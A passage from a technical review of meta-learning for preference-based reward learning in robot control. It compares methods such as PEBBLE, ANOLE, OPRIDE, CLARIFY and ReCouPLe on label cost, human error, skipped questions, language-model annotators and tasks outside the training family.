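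Pre-training also needed many labels on the half-cheetah, 40,000 for each of ten speeds, or 400,000 in total. Adapting to an unseen speed then took about 100 answers, while PEBBLE needed more than 1,000. That saves at least 900 answers per new speed, so it would take up to 445 new speeds to make up for the labels used in pre-training.

These calculations assume that every label takes the same effort to obtain. If a pre-training label takes a fraction $f$ of the effort of a human answer, the condition becomes $N > fP/s$. With $f = 0.01$, the savings on Meta-World make up for the initial labeling effort after about one task of average difficulty. In the experiments, labels were computed from known rewards, so $f$ was close to zero and any saving on new tasks was a gain. Whether this holds in a real application depends on whether somebody has already written reward functions for the earlier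 tasks.

Dong and colleagues argue that ordinary preference-based learning uses many labels on a single task, while their approach spreads a similar number across a family of tasks and produces a policy that can adapt to many new ones.

This could be true, but their experiments don't show it. ICRG used 5,000 labelled pairs of trajectories for each of 45 reaching tasks. That is more than PEBBLE needs to learn to close a window, which is probably harder than moving an arm to a point. So ICRG's meta-training used about a full single-task budget of labels for each task, rather than spreading one such budget over all 45. If a separate learner needed 4,000 answers per reaching task, ICRG would have to adapt to 57 new tasks to make up for the labels used in meta-training. ICPO used even more, 6.75 million labels on the same family of tasks, although labelling one action may take less effort than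 comparing two trajectories.

A direct test would fix the total number of labels, give half the experiments to single-task learners and half to meta-training, and compare performance as the number of new tasks grows. Dong and colleagues report no such experiment, and they did not compare their methods with any single-task method that learns from preferences. They suggest that language models could supply the labels, but this is an argument for a small $f$, which is separate from the claim that the total stays the same.

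### Does the saving survive a better single-task method?

PEBBLE dates from 2021, and every saving measured against it would be smaller against a newer single-task method that needs fewer answers. Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE without its initial exploration phase, which they say made little difference on robot-arm tasks. They also improved it by using shorter segments and updating the reward model more often, so their version was a reasonable baseline at the time.

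OPRIDE works offline, on a fixed dataset of unlabelled trajectories from the task. It trains several reward models on the answers so far and, for each reward model, a value function that estimates future return. If $V_i(\tau)$ is the value that model $i$ gives to trajectory $\tau$, the agent asks about the two trajectories that maximise

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_i(\tau_2)\big) - \big(V_j(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

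The expression is the difference between how far model $i$ and model $j$ each score the first trajectory above the second. If one model scores it 5 points higher and the other scores it 5 points lower, the expression equals 10, and the answer will contradict one of them. Two reward models can also disagree about details that hardly affect the return of any good policy. OPRIDE asks fewer questions about such details because it compares values instead of individual rewards.

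After the last answer, the method labels the whole dataset with the average predicted reward and trains a policy on it. It lowers the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so distant rewards count for less there, which limits the damage from overestimated rewards.

With ten answers per task, OPRIDE reached an average normalised score of 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks. The best of the four earlier offline methods tested scored 57.0, and the other three scored between 25.0 and 31.4. Most of the gain seems to come from how OPRIDE chooses its questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, where OPRIDE averaged 83.5. When they kept its discount rule but chose questions at random, the average fell to 58.1. Choosing questions by disagreement between reward models, much as Hejna and Sadigh do, gave 56.8.

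On the table's Sweep Into task, Hejna and Sadigh's method used 2,500 answers, while OPRIDE scored 71.6 with ten. Measured against OPRIDE, $s$ would be negative, so the pre-training would never break even. For ICRG, OPRIDE's ten answers on the reaching task would leave a saving of nine answers per task, and the break-even point would rise from 57 tasks to 25,000.

But OPRIDE also learns from a dataset that already contains competent behaviour. About 5% of the data come from a scripted policy with added perturbations, and Meta-World's scripted policies are written to solve its tasks. To see how much the data alone contribute, Yang, Hu and colleagues replaced the learned reward with zero everywhere, which gives the learner little incentive to depart from the recorded behaviour. Across the seven tasks in this test, the zero-reward learner averaged 36.7 with no answers, compared with 60.2 for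 OPRIDE. On the pushing task, it scored 57.5 to OPRIDE's 59.1 and did better than all four earlier methods did with ten answers.

Their theory makes the same division. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the discount factor, they bound the gap between the learned policy and the best policy by

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset, $C$ measures how poorly it covers the best policy's behaviour, $K$ is the number of answers and $d$ measures the complexity of the possible return functions. (When the questions also come from recorded trajectories, there is a further term that shrinks with $N$ but not with $K$.) More answers reduce only the second term, and halving it takes four times as many. Good data reduce the first. Meta-training can be understood as a way to reduce $d$, by narrowing the possible objectives to those of one family before the first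 question.

The comparison with PEBBLE therefore still holds, since both PEBBLE and Hejna and Sadigh's agent have to collect their own experience on a new task. But OPRIDE shows that an agent can learn from ten answers without meta-training. Where suitable recordings of the new task exist, needing 20 times fewer answers than PEBBLE is no longer good evidence that meta-training saves any. If a robot faces a task that nobody has recorded, OPRIDE has nothing to learn from, and meta-training may still reduce the number of answers needed.

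### Which methods have met in the same experiment

Few of these methods have been compared with each other. Ren and colleagues compared ANOLE with other ways to choose questions and with modified versions of PEARL, but not with reward-model adaptation. Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with PEBBLE, with learning from true rewards, and with a method that learns from examples of successful states. On the half-cheetah, 200 answers led to better final performance than 200 states from an expert policy. Dong and colleagues used two outside baselines, both of which relied on true rewards. In its main experiments, OPRIDE was compared only with offline methods that learn one task at a time.

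The main exception is PrefO2O, which Wang and colleagues tested directly against Hejna and Sadigh's method, though with far fewer labels from earlier tasks than Hejna and Sadigh had used. The forward-backward approach and OPRIDE were each compared with OPRL, an earlier offline method, but on different tasks, so the results do not show which of the two is better.

None of these experiments compared ANOLE, reward-model adaptation, an in-context transformer and a model trained without rewards on the same new tasks with the same answers. Results from separate papers on tasks with the same name are not a substitute, because the papers can use different measures. On Sweep Into, for example, Hejna and Sadigh report the success rate, while Yang, Hu and colleagues report a normalised return.

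## Which questions people can answer, and what their mistakes do

People find some comparisons much harder than others, but estimates of how many answers an agent needs usually use the same error rate for every question. An agent that tries to pick the most informative question may show a person two clips that look the same to them.

The Bradley-Terry model describes part of this difficulty. It gives an error rate of about 47%, close to chance, when two returns differ by 0.1, and about 12% when they differ by 2.

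### Informative for whom?

Suppose the runner's target speed is either 1 or 3 m/s, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent can ask the oracle to compare 1.95 with 2.05 m/s, or 1 with 3 m/s. Either comparison would identify the target speed if the oracle never made mistakes. But for one-step segments, the returns differ by 0.1 in the first comparison and by 2 in the second.

Let $p_z$ be the probability that the person prefers the first segment if her task is $z$, and let $H$ be the binary entropy in bits. The information that her answer gives about the task is

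$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_z[p_z]\big) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(p_z)\big].$$

The first term measures the uncertainty in the agent's prediction of her answer, and the second measures how unsure she would be herself. The agent cannot predict either answer, so the first term is 1 bit for both comparisons. The second term is 0.998 bits for the close pair and 0.527 for the clear one. Subtracting it leaves 0.002 bits of information from the close pair and 0.473 from the clear one. The clear question is over 250 times as informative, so the agent should ask questions whose answers it can't predict but the person is fairly sure of.

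By this formula, informative questions are also fairly clear. The conflict arises because the agent estimates $p_z$ with its own models, which may be sensitive to details that people don't notice. Suppose two reward models predict 90% and 10% for a pair of clips in which a robot's elbow differs by a few degrees. If a person were as sure of her answer as either model predicts, it would provide 0.53 bits. If she sees no difference and guesses, her answer provides no information, but the reward model is still trained on it as if it were a preference. Choosing questions by disagreement probably makes such pairs more common over time, because earlier answers have already made the models agree on the differences people can see.

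OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues' offline method, may avoid some of these questions because it compares long-term values, but its selection rule doesn't account for whether a viewer could see the difference either.

Questions also become harder to answer as the search nears the target. If the agent compares two speeds with midpoint $m$, the rewards per step differ by at most $2|v^*-m|$. Once the target is known to lie within 0.05 m/s of the midpoint, the difference is at most 0.1, whatever the two speeds are. This hardly matters for the runner, since a speed that is off by 0.1 m/s loses only 0.1 in reward per step. It matters more for a robot putting a peg in a hole, where an error of a few millimetres can make it fail.

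### One user, four tasks

Hejna and Sadigh ran into this problem when they replaced their simulated oracle with a person. The pairs on which their reward models disagreed most often looked identical to her. They made three changes:

- The user could skip a question, although a skipped question still counted towards the total.
- The agent chose more questions at random, including the first half of all questions on the two Meta-World tasks.
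- The policy trained for 10,000 or 20,000 steps between batches of questions, instead of 5,000.

One experienced user then trained policies with this method and with PEBBLE on four tasks.

| Task | Questions per policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a hidden goal | 36 | Higher reward than PEBBLE |
| Reaching a hidden goal with a simple arm | 48 | Higher reward than PEBBLE |
| Window Close | 64 | PEBBLE failed completely |
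| Door Close | 100 | PEBBLE made considerable progress |

PEBBLE may have done better at closing the door because the arm can close it just by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward model rewarded the arm for grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of pre-training that restricts the reward model too much.

Their paper shows the shares of correct, incorrect and skipped answers as bars without numbers. According to the text, the user seldom skipped questions and was relatively accurate. On the window and door tasks, she skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes with the pre-trained reward model than with PEBBLE. The pre-trained model led the arm to interact with objects early, so the clips showed visible differences. In one late question about the window, for example, the user could choose between a closed window and an open one, while with PEBBLE she had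 to compare two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

PEBBLE therefore received worse answers and also had no earlier data to learn from. Getting better answers is a real advantage of pre-training, but tests with an error-free simulated oracle cannot show it, because the oracle answers hard pairs as accurately as easy ones.

Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the arm-reaching task, bringing the total to four. Each person gave 48 answers per method. The pre-trained reward model did better than PEBBLE for all four users. Its performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward, but this threshold is based on only four policies.

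Requiring the reward model to match 95% of the answers may explain part of the decline. If 12 of 48 answers are wrong, a model with the true reward matches only 36. To reach 95%, a model has to match 46, so it must reproduce at least ten of the mistakes. A lower threshold might make the method more tolerant of wrong answers.

The trial did not test whether questions for people should be chosen by disagreement at all. Hejna and Sadigh did an ablation of this rule, but a program gave the answers. With a person answering, the rule could help less or even make results worse.

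### Reading a goal from a screen

The participant in ANOLE's human trial had an easier job. Ren and colleagues showed each trajectory only as a two-dimensional drawing of the robot's path, with the goal direction drawn in the same coordinates. For the half-cheetah, which can only move along a line, the horizontal axis showed time. The participant chose the path that better matched the assigned goal.

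The trial covered three task families: the half-cheetah moving forwards or backwards, the ant doing the same, and the ant moving in random directions. Each family had 20 runs of ten questions. People made about 37 mistakes in the 600 answers, an average error rate of 6.2%. The returns were better than with the simulated oracle, which made more mistakes. Ren and colleagues did not report human results for the competing ways to choose questions, so the trial shows that ANOLE works with human answers but not that it needs fewer of them than a simpler method.

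The low error rate shows that a person can compare two paths against a given direction. It is weak evidence of how well she could judge videos of a walking robot, where swinging legs and a moving camera might distract her. None of the three families varied the speed or the exact destination, which may be harder to judge.

A study that assigns people a goal leaves open whether they can use comparisons to express wishes of their own. Someone who wants her robot to walk "more carefully" may not know what she means until she has seen several gaits. She may care about something that none of the training tasks rewarded, or change her mind halfway through. Assigning a goal removes these difficulties and supplies the correct answers needed to calculate an error rate.

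Researchers need another measure for a user's own wishes, such as whether she gives the same answer twice or whether she prefers the final behaviour to the alternatives. Ng, Chen and colleagues used the second measure in their diffusion-planner trial.

### Mistakes that repetition cannot fix

Researchers often use programs to imitate imperfect people. *B-Pref* set the pattern in 2021 by starting with a perfectly rational teacher and adding flaws. One version answers at random with probabilities that depend on the difference in return, and another flips its answer with a fixed probability. A third is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip. It scores a segment of $H$ steps by

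$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

instead of the plain sum. Suppose one clip has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another has 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first has the higher return, 3 against 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the short-sighted teacher scores them 0.875 and 1, and prefers the second every time.

B-Pref's simulated teachers don't make every kind of mistake that people make. The table groups five kinds of mistake by whether asking the same question again would help.

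| Kind of error | Example | Does asking again help? | What allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | She presses the wrong button | Yes, quickly | ANOLE's count of mismatches |
| Errors on close pairs | Two speeds look almost the same | Yes, but slowly | Bradley-Terry reward models, POEM's margin |
| Repeated misunderstanding | She reads the goal arrow backwards | No | None of the methods |
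| Changing standards | She first rewards any movement, later only progress | No | Comparing only behaviour judged close together in time |
| Differences between people | Two users want different speeds | No | Adapting to each user separately |

Asking the same question repeatedly helps when the answers are independent and each is right more than half the time. With a slip rate of 20%, the majority of three answers is right 90% of the time. For a pair whose returns differ by 0.1, reaching 90% under the Bradley-Terry model takes about 650 answers. This assumes the person judges the pair afresh each time, but a real person would remember their first answer or notice the same misleading detail again. In practice, an agent should replace the pair with a clearer one.

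A person who misunderstands the questions can give answers that are consistent but wrong. If she reads the arrow backwards in every forwards-or-backwards question, all her answers fit the opposite task. ANOLE would return that task, and a reward model would learn the true reward with its sign reversed. No analysis of the answers alone can detect this, but she would probably notice if the agent showed her the resulting behaviour before she accepted it.

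Confusion does less damage if it ends early. Ren and colleagues simulated this with an oracle that answered the first two of ten questions wrongly, which is as many errors as ANOLE allows for, and the rest correctly. They plotted the results but did not discuss them.

High error rates can also mean that people are not pursuing the assumed goal. In the pen-turning datasets that Yang, Hsu and colleagues used, more than half of the human answers contradicted the true reward. Slips and close pairs should not push the error rate above 50%, so unless chance played a large part, people were judging the pen's movement by something other than the reward function. Calling their answers errors assumes that the function describes what they should have wanted.

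### What to do with a skipped question

A person who has to answer every question will guess when she cannot see a difference between the two trajectories, and half her guesses will be wrong. These mistakes would soon use up the two that ANOLE allows. If she could skip a question, she would lose only that question, but Ren and colleagues' problem statement requires the oracle to choose one of the trajectories.

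A skip can mean different things. Hejna and Sadigh's user skipped when she could not decide. B-Pref's skipping teacher skips when both segments have low returns, for example when neither clip shows anything close to the task. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, describes another simulated teacher that labels two segments as equally good if their returns differ by less than a threshold. The reward model then trains with a label of 0.5, which pushes its predicted returns for the two segments together.

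Rating two behaviours as equal is right if the person has seen both clearly and has no preference. If she could not see whether the gripper was holding the handle, the same rating teaches the model that holding the handle makes no difference. An interface could avoid this by offering separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot tell".

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the questions a person skipped to choose better questions. It learns a single task from recorded data, without meta-training. It trains an encoder to turn each trajectory segment into an embedding, using two losses based on the answers so far. The ambiguity loss moves the embeddings of two segments apart if the person could choose between them and together if she could not. On its own, this loss could map all ambiguous segments to one point, and it ignores which segment was better.

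The quadrilateral loss therefore takes two comparisons with clear answers. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the embeddings of the winner and loser in one comparison, $u^+$ and $u^-$ those in the other, and $\ell$ the distance between embeddings. Training maximises

$$\ell(z^+,u^-) + \ell(u^+,z^-) - \ell(z^+,u^+) - \ell(z^-,u^-),$$

which brings winners closer to winners and losers closer to losers. Since any two clear comparisons can form a training example, a small set of answers provides many examples.

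To find questions the person can answer, CLARIFY filters pairs of segments by how often people or simulated teachers could answer earlier questions about segments the same distance apart. A distance at which 80% of earlier questions had clear answers gets almost three times the weight of one at which 60% did. Among the pairs that pass this filter, the method picks those on which its reward models disagree most, to get a useful answer.

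Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with a program that declined close comparisons, at two levels of strictness. CLARIFY had the best average result in 17 of 18 combinations of task and strictness. On the seven Meta-World tasks, its success rate averaged 57.8% at the milder setting and 54.6% at the stricter one. The best earlier method on average, OPRL, reached 45.7% and 40.3%. Offline learning with true rewards averaged 87.0%, so clearer questions closed only part of the gap between OPRL and learning from true rewards. Mu and colleagues also report that CLARIFY did better than earlier methods with human labelers, who found the options in its questions easier to tell apart.

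CLARIFY is hard to use when adapting from ten answers because it needs examples of answered and skipped questions before it can recognise clear ones. Meta-training could supply those examples. People's ability to tell two arm movements apart probably changes less from task to task than their preference between them, so an encoder trained on earlier tasks might work from the first question on a new one. None of the meta-learning methods covered here filters questions this way.

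### When standards change, and when people differ

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied how raters' standards change, using data from 50 people who watched agents learn three video games: bowling, searching for treasure, and hide and seek. Participants rated the agent continuously on a scale from −1 to 1 rather than comparing clips. They did this for five minutes in the bowling game and ten minutes in each of the others.

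People often gave nearly identical behaviour very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, since a person may reward an agent for exploring at first and penalise the same behaviour later. Their evidence does not show whether rising expectations or lapses of attention caused the inconsistency. The pattern was less obvious in bowling, where episodes are shorter.

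Pref-GUIDE turns the ratings into comparisons, but only between moments that are close in time. A window of ten ratings covers five seconds and yields 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair gets a label of 0.5. The reward model then trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Some changes in a person's standards don't affect comparisons. If she becomes stricter and lowers every rating by 0.3, the order within each pair stays the same. But if she stops valuing exploration and starts valuing progress, the order can reverse. Only the short window keeps the two standards out of the same comparison, and the reward model still has to fit comparisons from both periods. Hejna and Sadigh's agent has a similar problem because it weights early and late answers equally. ANOLE's user can answer all ten questions in a few minutes, which leaves less time for her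 standards to change.

For the 15 participants with the highest scores on cognitive tests, reward models trained on comparisons led to better agents in all three games than models trained directly on the ratings. Removing either the short window or the allowance for near-ties worsened performance. With all 50 participants, however, the comparison method did slightly worse than direct training on ratings in the treasure game.

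Ji and Chen then averaged the 50 personal reward models' votes on each pair and trained new models on the averages. This worked best both with all participants and with only the top 15. In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, the resulting agents outperformed agents trained with expert-designed rewards.

Voting worked here because everyone was judging the same task, so most disagreement was noise. When an agent adapts to one user, disagreement between users can reflect the preferences it needs to learn. Suppose one user wants a runner to move at 1 m/s and another wants 3 m/s. For any two speeds in between, the first user votes for the slower and the second for the faster, so every vote is a tie. The consensus would treat all speeds from 1 to 3 m/s as equally good and serve neither user reliably. Pooling answers makes sense for preferences people share, such as not knocking things over, but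 each user's own answers should decide the rest.

### Asking a model instead of a person

Language and vision models could answer far more questions than a person would. In Dong and colleagues' DarkRoom pilot, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on 100 pairs of trajectories. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but even that would be lower than the human error rate in ANOLE's trial.

The model also received better information than a viewer would, because its input listed exact grid positions. In one pair, the agent spent 68 and 71 steps at the goal, a difference a viewer would hardly notice. An annotator with access to exact states may therefore make few mistakes on close pairs.

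A language model used as an annotator can still make systematic mistakes. The Qwen2.5 models' counting failures in the pilot are more like a repeated misunderstanding than a slip. Newer models may well count correctly, but any annotator with a consistent bias would pass it on to every task it labels. Asking the same model again would not reveal the bias, but comparing a sample of its labels with human answers might.

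The more basic limitation is that the prompt contained the goal and the scoring rule. Anyone who can write such a prompt already knows the reward function and could compute the labels without a language model. Language models are more useful for tasks that someone can describe in words but not in code, such as closing a window gently. They could label many such tasks for meta-training, where researchers choose the tasks and so know the goals.

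On a new task, the agent has to learn the goal. A model may predict that most people want a robot to move quietly at night, and this could be a good starting point. But the model can't determine that a particular user would rather have the robot finish quickly unless she has said so or shown it through her choices.

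## When the new task is unlike the training tasks

Ten answers can be enough because meta-training has already ruled out almost everything a robot could do. If a robot has practised only running forwards and backwards, one reliable answer identifies which one a person wants. But if she wants something else, her answers can't recover a behaviour that meta-training has ruled out.

Suppose the user wants the runner to jump on the spot. ANOLE shows her pairs of clips from meta-training, and each time she picks the one in which the runner gets higher off the ground. The preference predictor has only learned about running forwards and backwards, so every answer counts for one direction and against the other. If six of her ten answers happen to favour the clip in which the runner moves further forwards, "forwards" ends with four mismatches and "backwards" with six. ANOLE can't reject both candidates,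 so it returns the one with fewer mismatches, and the runner runs forwards.

### A warning in the mismatch count

Four mismatches in ten answers is a lot, so the agent could treat a high count as a sign that the right task is missing. To see how well this would work, suppose height has nothing to do with direction, so each of her answers is equally likely to match either candidate. The winner then has 3.8 mismatches on average. If another user does want one of the two directions but gets 20% of her answers wrong, the right candidate has two mismatches on average.

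The table shows how often a warning would correctly flag the user who wants a jump, and how often it would wrongly flag a user who wants one of the two directions.

| Warn if the winner has | Jump detected | False alarms, 20% errors | False alarms, 6.2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more mismatches | 89% | 32% | 2% |
| 4 or more | 66% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 25% | 3% | under 0.1% |

If one new task in twenty lies outside the family and the agent warns at four mismatches, only 22% of its warnings are genuine at the error rate in Ren and colleagues' main experiments. At the 6.2% error rate of their human trial, 70% of warnings at three mismatches would be genuine. But a new user's error rate is unknown to the agent, and careless answers raise the number of mismatches just as an unfamiliar objective does.

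A larger pool of candidates weakens the warning further, because one of them may fit by luck. With 18 candidates whose predictions are unrelated to the answers and to each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one has two or fewer mismatches, and two is the number of errors ANOLE allows for. Real candidates resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower.

More answers help in the two-direction case. With 50 answers and 20% errors, a warning at 17 mismatches would catch 98% of the jumping users and wrongly flag about 1% of the others. But the warning fails if jumping and running forwards tend to occur together. If the higher clip is also the more forward one in 80% of pairs, a jumping user who never errs contradicts "forwards" in 20% of her answers, as does a user who wants the runner to go forwards but errs 20% of the time. These two users can't be distinguished by counting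 mismatches, although an agent that checked which answers disagreed might notice that they all favoured the higher clip.

Showing her the chosen behaviour would expose the mistake more reliably, as it would for a user who misread the goal arrow. But ANOLE would still have no policy that jumps.

### Old rewards and new objectives

Hejna and Sadigh's method is more flexible because it changes the reward model's weights and trains a new policy. But they expect that learning a reward model from scratch would work better than adapting an old one if the new task is far outside the training distribution.

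Their human trial on closing a door suggests why. The pre-trained reward model scored grasping the handle higher than slamming the door. Suppose the model gives a weight of 1 to holding the handle and 0.2 to moving the door. Holding the handle without moving the door then scores higher than slamming it shut. If the user prefers the slam, one gradient step with the step size from the window example changes the weights to 0.66 and 0.54, and the slam still scores lower. The model needs a second identical answer to reverse the order, whereas a model that starts from zero needs only one.

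Giving one extra answer is a minor burden. A bigger problem may be that the arm never slams into the door, because its policy learns from a reward that leads it to the handle, so the user has no clip of a slam to prefer.

However, the door result is weak evidence, because it comes from one user and the pre-trained model did well on the same task when a program answered the questions. Pre-training can evidently over-constrain a reward model, but nobody has measured how different a task must be from the training tasks before this outweighs the benefit of pre-training.

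Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more systematic test, using rewards instead of comparisons. Their method, MetaBFM, combines ordinary meta-reinforcement learning with a model similar to the forward-backward models described earlier. The policy learns to choose actions with a high

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{SF}(s,a,z) + \alpha\, Q_R(s,a).$$

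Here $Q_{SF}$ estimates returns for any reward that a vector $z$ can describe, and needs no training rewards. $Q_R$ learns from the rewards of the training tasks, or from a curiosity bonus when the agent should explore. Because α is an input to the policy, one trained agent can work in two modes. It follows rewards as a normal meta-trained agent does when α = 1, and when α = 0 it fits $z$ to the rewards it has observed and uses that $z$ to choose actions.

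They trained a simulated walker in 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, but with only one objective, walking forwards. On new bodies, the reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-reinforcement learning at walking, standing and running. When the reward was for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, ordinary meta-reinforcement learning did not respond to it. Fitting $z$ worked on all three, and performance kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task used in training.

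On Meta-World, MetaBFM could pursue a new objective with movements it had already learned, but it couldn't produce a new skill. After training on 45 manipulation tasks, it failed on the five held-out tasks in both modes. It could learn to reach hidden target positions in all 50 environments by fitting $z$, provided that the targets came from places the agent had visited while exploring.

If the same is true for preferences, whether the runner can learn to jump depends largely on whether pre-training included jumping. Fitting $z$ to comparisons, as Yang, Hsu and colleagues do, would then find the behaviour, as long as the features represent height. But MetaBFM received a numerical reward at every step, over up to 30 episodes, so its success is weak evidence of what a policy could learn from ten answers.

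Two other recent papers also rely on rewards when testing agents outside the training distribution, so they don't show how an agent would adapt using only comparisons. *METTA* (2026) treats Meta-World's held-out task families as out-of-distribution. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent called MetaSTAR reached high performance within its first episode on out-of-distribution tasks.

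### When the environment changes

A person may want a familiar behavior in an environment with different physics. Suppose the runner trained on a dry track and now has to run at 2 m/s on ice. ANOLE's questions use clips from training, so the person's answers can still identify the right speed, but the policy for that speed slips and falls on ice. More answers wouldn't fix this, because they would only confirm the speed.

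Ren and colleagues acknowledge that ANOLE cannot adapt to changed dynamics. They suggest combining it with a module that infers how the environment behaves. They also note that it is unclear how people answer questions about clips of movements that could not happen in the new environment.

An agent can identify the dynamics without human input, because each transition $(s,a,s')$ shows what an action did, even when no reward is available. Grigsby and colleagues use this in MetaBFM, where a sequence model summarises the agent's recent transitions in a vector. The model learns to do this by predicting which action connected two states and by predicting a representation of the next state. The policy receives the vector along with the current state.

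They tested this idea on a simulated humanoid that had to imitate recorded human motion under varying wind and gravity. The table gives the average error in the humanoid's joint positions.

| Training | Familiar dynamics | Unfamiliar dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied, without inferring the dynamics | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with inferred dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

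Training under varied conditions made the humanoid more robust but less precise, because a policy that cannot tell the conditions apart has to compromise between them. Inferring the dynamics recovered most of the lost precision, but it helped less under unfamiliar conditions, where most of the improvement came from varied training.

This suggests that an agent adapting from preferences should learn the dynamics from its own transitions and ask people only about the objective. Hejna and Sadigh's method can already adapt to changed dynamics, though more slowly, by training a new policy in the new environment. The reward model still has to give sensible rewards there.

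### Preferences that no step reward can express

Ren, Hejna and their colleagues score a trajectory by adding up scores for its steps. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some preferences cannot be represented this way if the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier.

One of their examples is an agent that should choose a different action in each of two states. Imagine a robot that lays two places at a table with red or blue cups, for a person who wants one cup of each colour. The state records which place the robot is laying but not which cup it has already put down. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for a cup at the first and second place. She prefers red then blue to red then red, so

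$$r_1(\text{red}) + r_2(\text{blue}) > r_1(\text{red}) + r_2(\text{red}),$$

which means that $r_2(\text{blue}) > r_2(\text{red})$. But she also prefers blue then red to blue then blue, and this requires $r_2(\text{red}) > r_2(\text{blue})$. No reward satisfies both conditions. If she compares these two pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives both colours the same reward at the second place and predicts each answer with 50% probability, however many answers she gives.

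This case is easy to fix by adding the colour of the first cup to the state, so that a reward can favour the other colour at the second place. Knowing in advance what the state must record is harder, because the person may care about something the designers left out.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and checked whether a reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. But random sets may not resemble what people want, and some failures matter little in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, so nobody watching them could see a difference.

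Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several dimensions can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies, but leaves preferences between trajectories to future work.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments with the same states and actions but different dynamics, yet no single reward that works in both. So a reward model that perfectly captures what a person wants in the training environment may not capture it in a new one.

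### Asking for a reason

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature from tasks that look suitable. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, a model that rewards redness fits all the person's answers but fails when the larger box is blue.

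Their method, ReCouPLe, asks for a short reason with each answer, such as "because the box is larger". A frozen language model turns this reason into a vector ψ and the description of the task into a vector θ. An encoder turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and the trajectory's reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

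Training requires the first part's reward to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also requires the remainder to contribute the same reward to both trajectories.

Suppose φ has one entry for size and one for redness. Picking up a large red box gives $(1,1)$, picking up a small blue one gives $(-1,-1)$, and θ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The rewards are 1.4 and −1.4, so the large box correctly ranks higher. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box scores −0.2 and the small red one 0.2, which is the wrong order. The reason points along $(1,0)$, so redness belongs to the remainder, and the stricter version pushes the redness entry of θ towards zero. If that entry reaches zero, the large box scores 0.6 and the small one −0.6, whatever their colours.

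In simulated tests with cubes, this worked well on most tasks. The model trained on two tasks, and the larger cube was always red in one and always blue in the other. When the colours were swapped, it judged 60% of comparisons on the picking task correctly without reasons and 82% with them. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it still judged 78% correctly.

Hwang and colleagues also tested transfer to a new task. They trained their model with 2,000 labelled comparisons for each of three Meta-World tasks: pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall. The held-out task was picking and placing without the wall, and the model received no new comparisons for it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model judged correctly, averaged over three random seeds.

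| Training | Pick and place with wall (trained) | Pick and place (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 57.7 | 54.7 |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 64.7 | 55.3 |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 65.0 | 66.3 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 65.7 | 62.7 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model without reasons had learned almost nothing it could use on the held-out task. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also did better there than those trained on the alternatives. But the new task is one of the training tasks with the wall removed, a much smaller change than going from running to jumping. The model also needed no new answers because the description in words told it what the task was. A program, rather than a person, produced all the reasons from the known components of Meta-World's reward functions.

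Reasons could still help with the jump. If the user says she prefers a clip "because it gets further off the ground", her first answer already shows that direction does not matter. To use that reason, the agent would need to connect the phrase with height, and ReCouPLe's experiments do not test reasons that are absent from training.

### Who chooses the training objectives

In most of the experiments, meta-training relies on hand-written reward functions, so preference-based adaptation has moved reward design to an earlier stage. This is awkward because the field's main motivation is that rewards are hard to write. Hejna and Sadigh argue that "constructing reward functions for an entire family of tasks is impractical", yet their pre-training on Meta-World uses 250 reward functions from the benchmark.

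One reply is that designers have to do this work only once. Experts can write the rewards for a simulator, which gives them the exact position of every object, and later users need only compare clips. Hejna and Sadigh add that a real robot may then need fewer sensors, because nobody has to measure the reward. This answers the objection about labour well if enough people use the robot afterwards.

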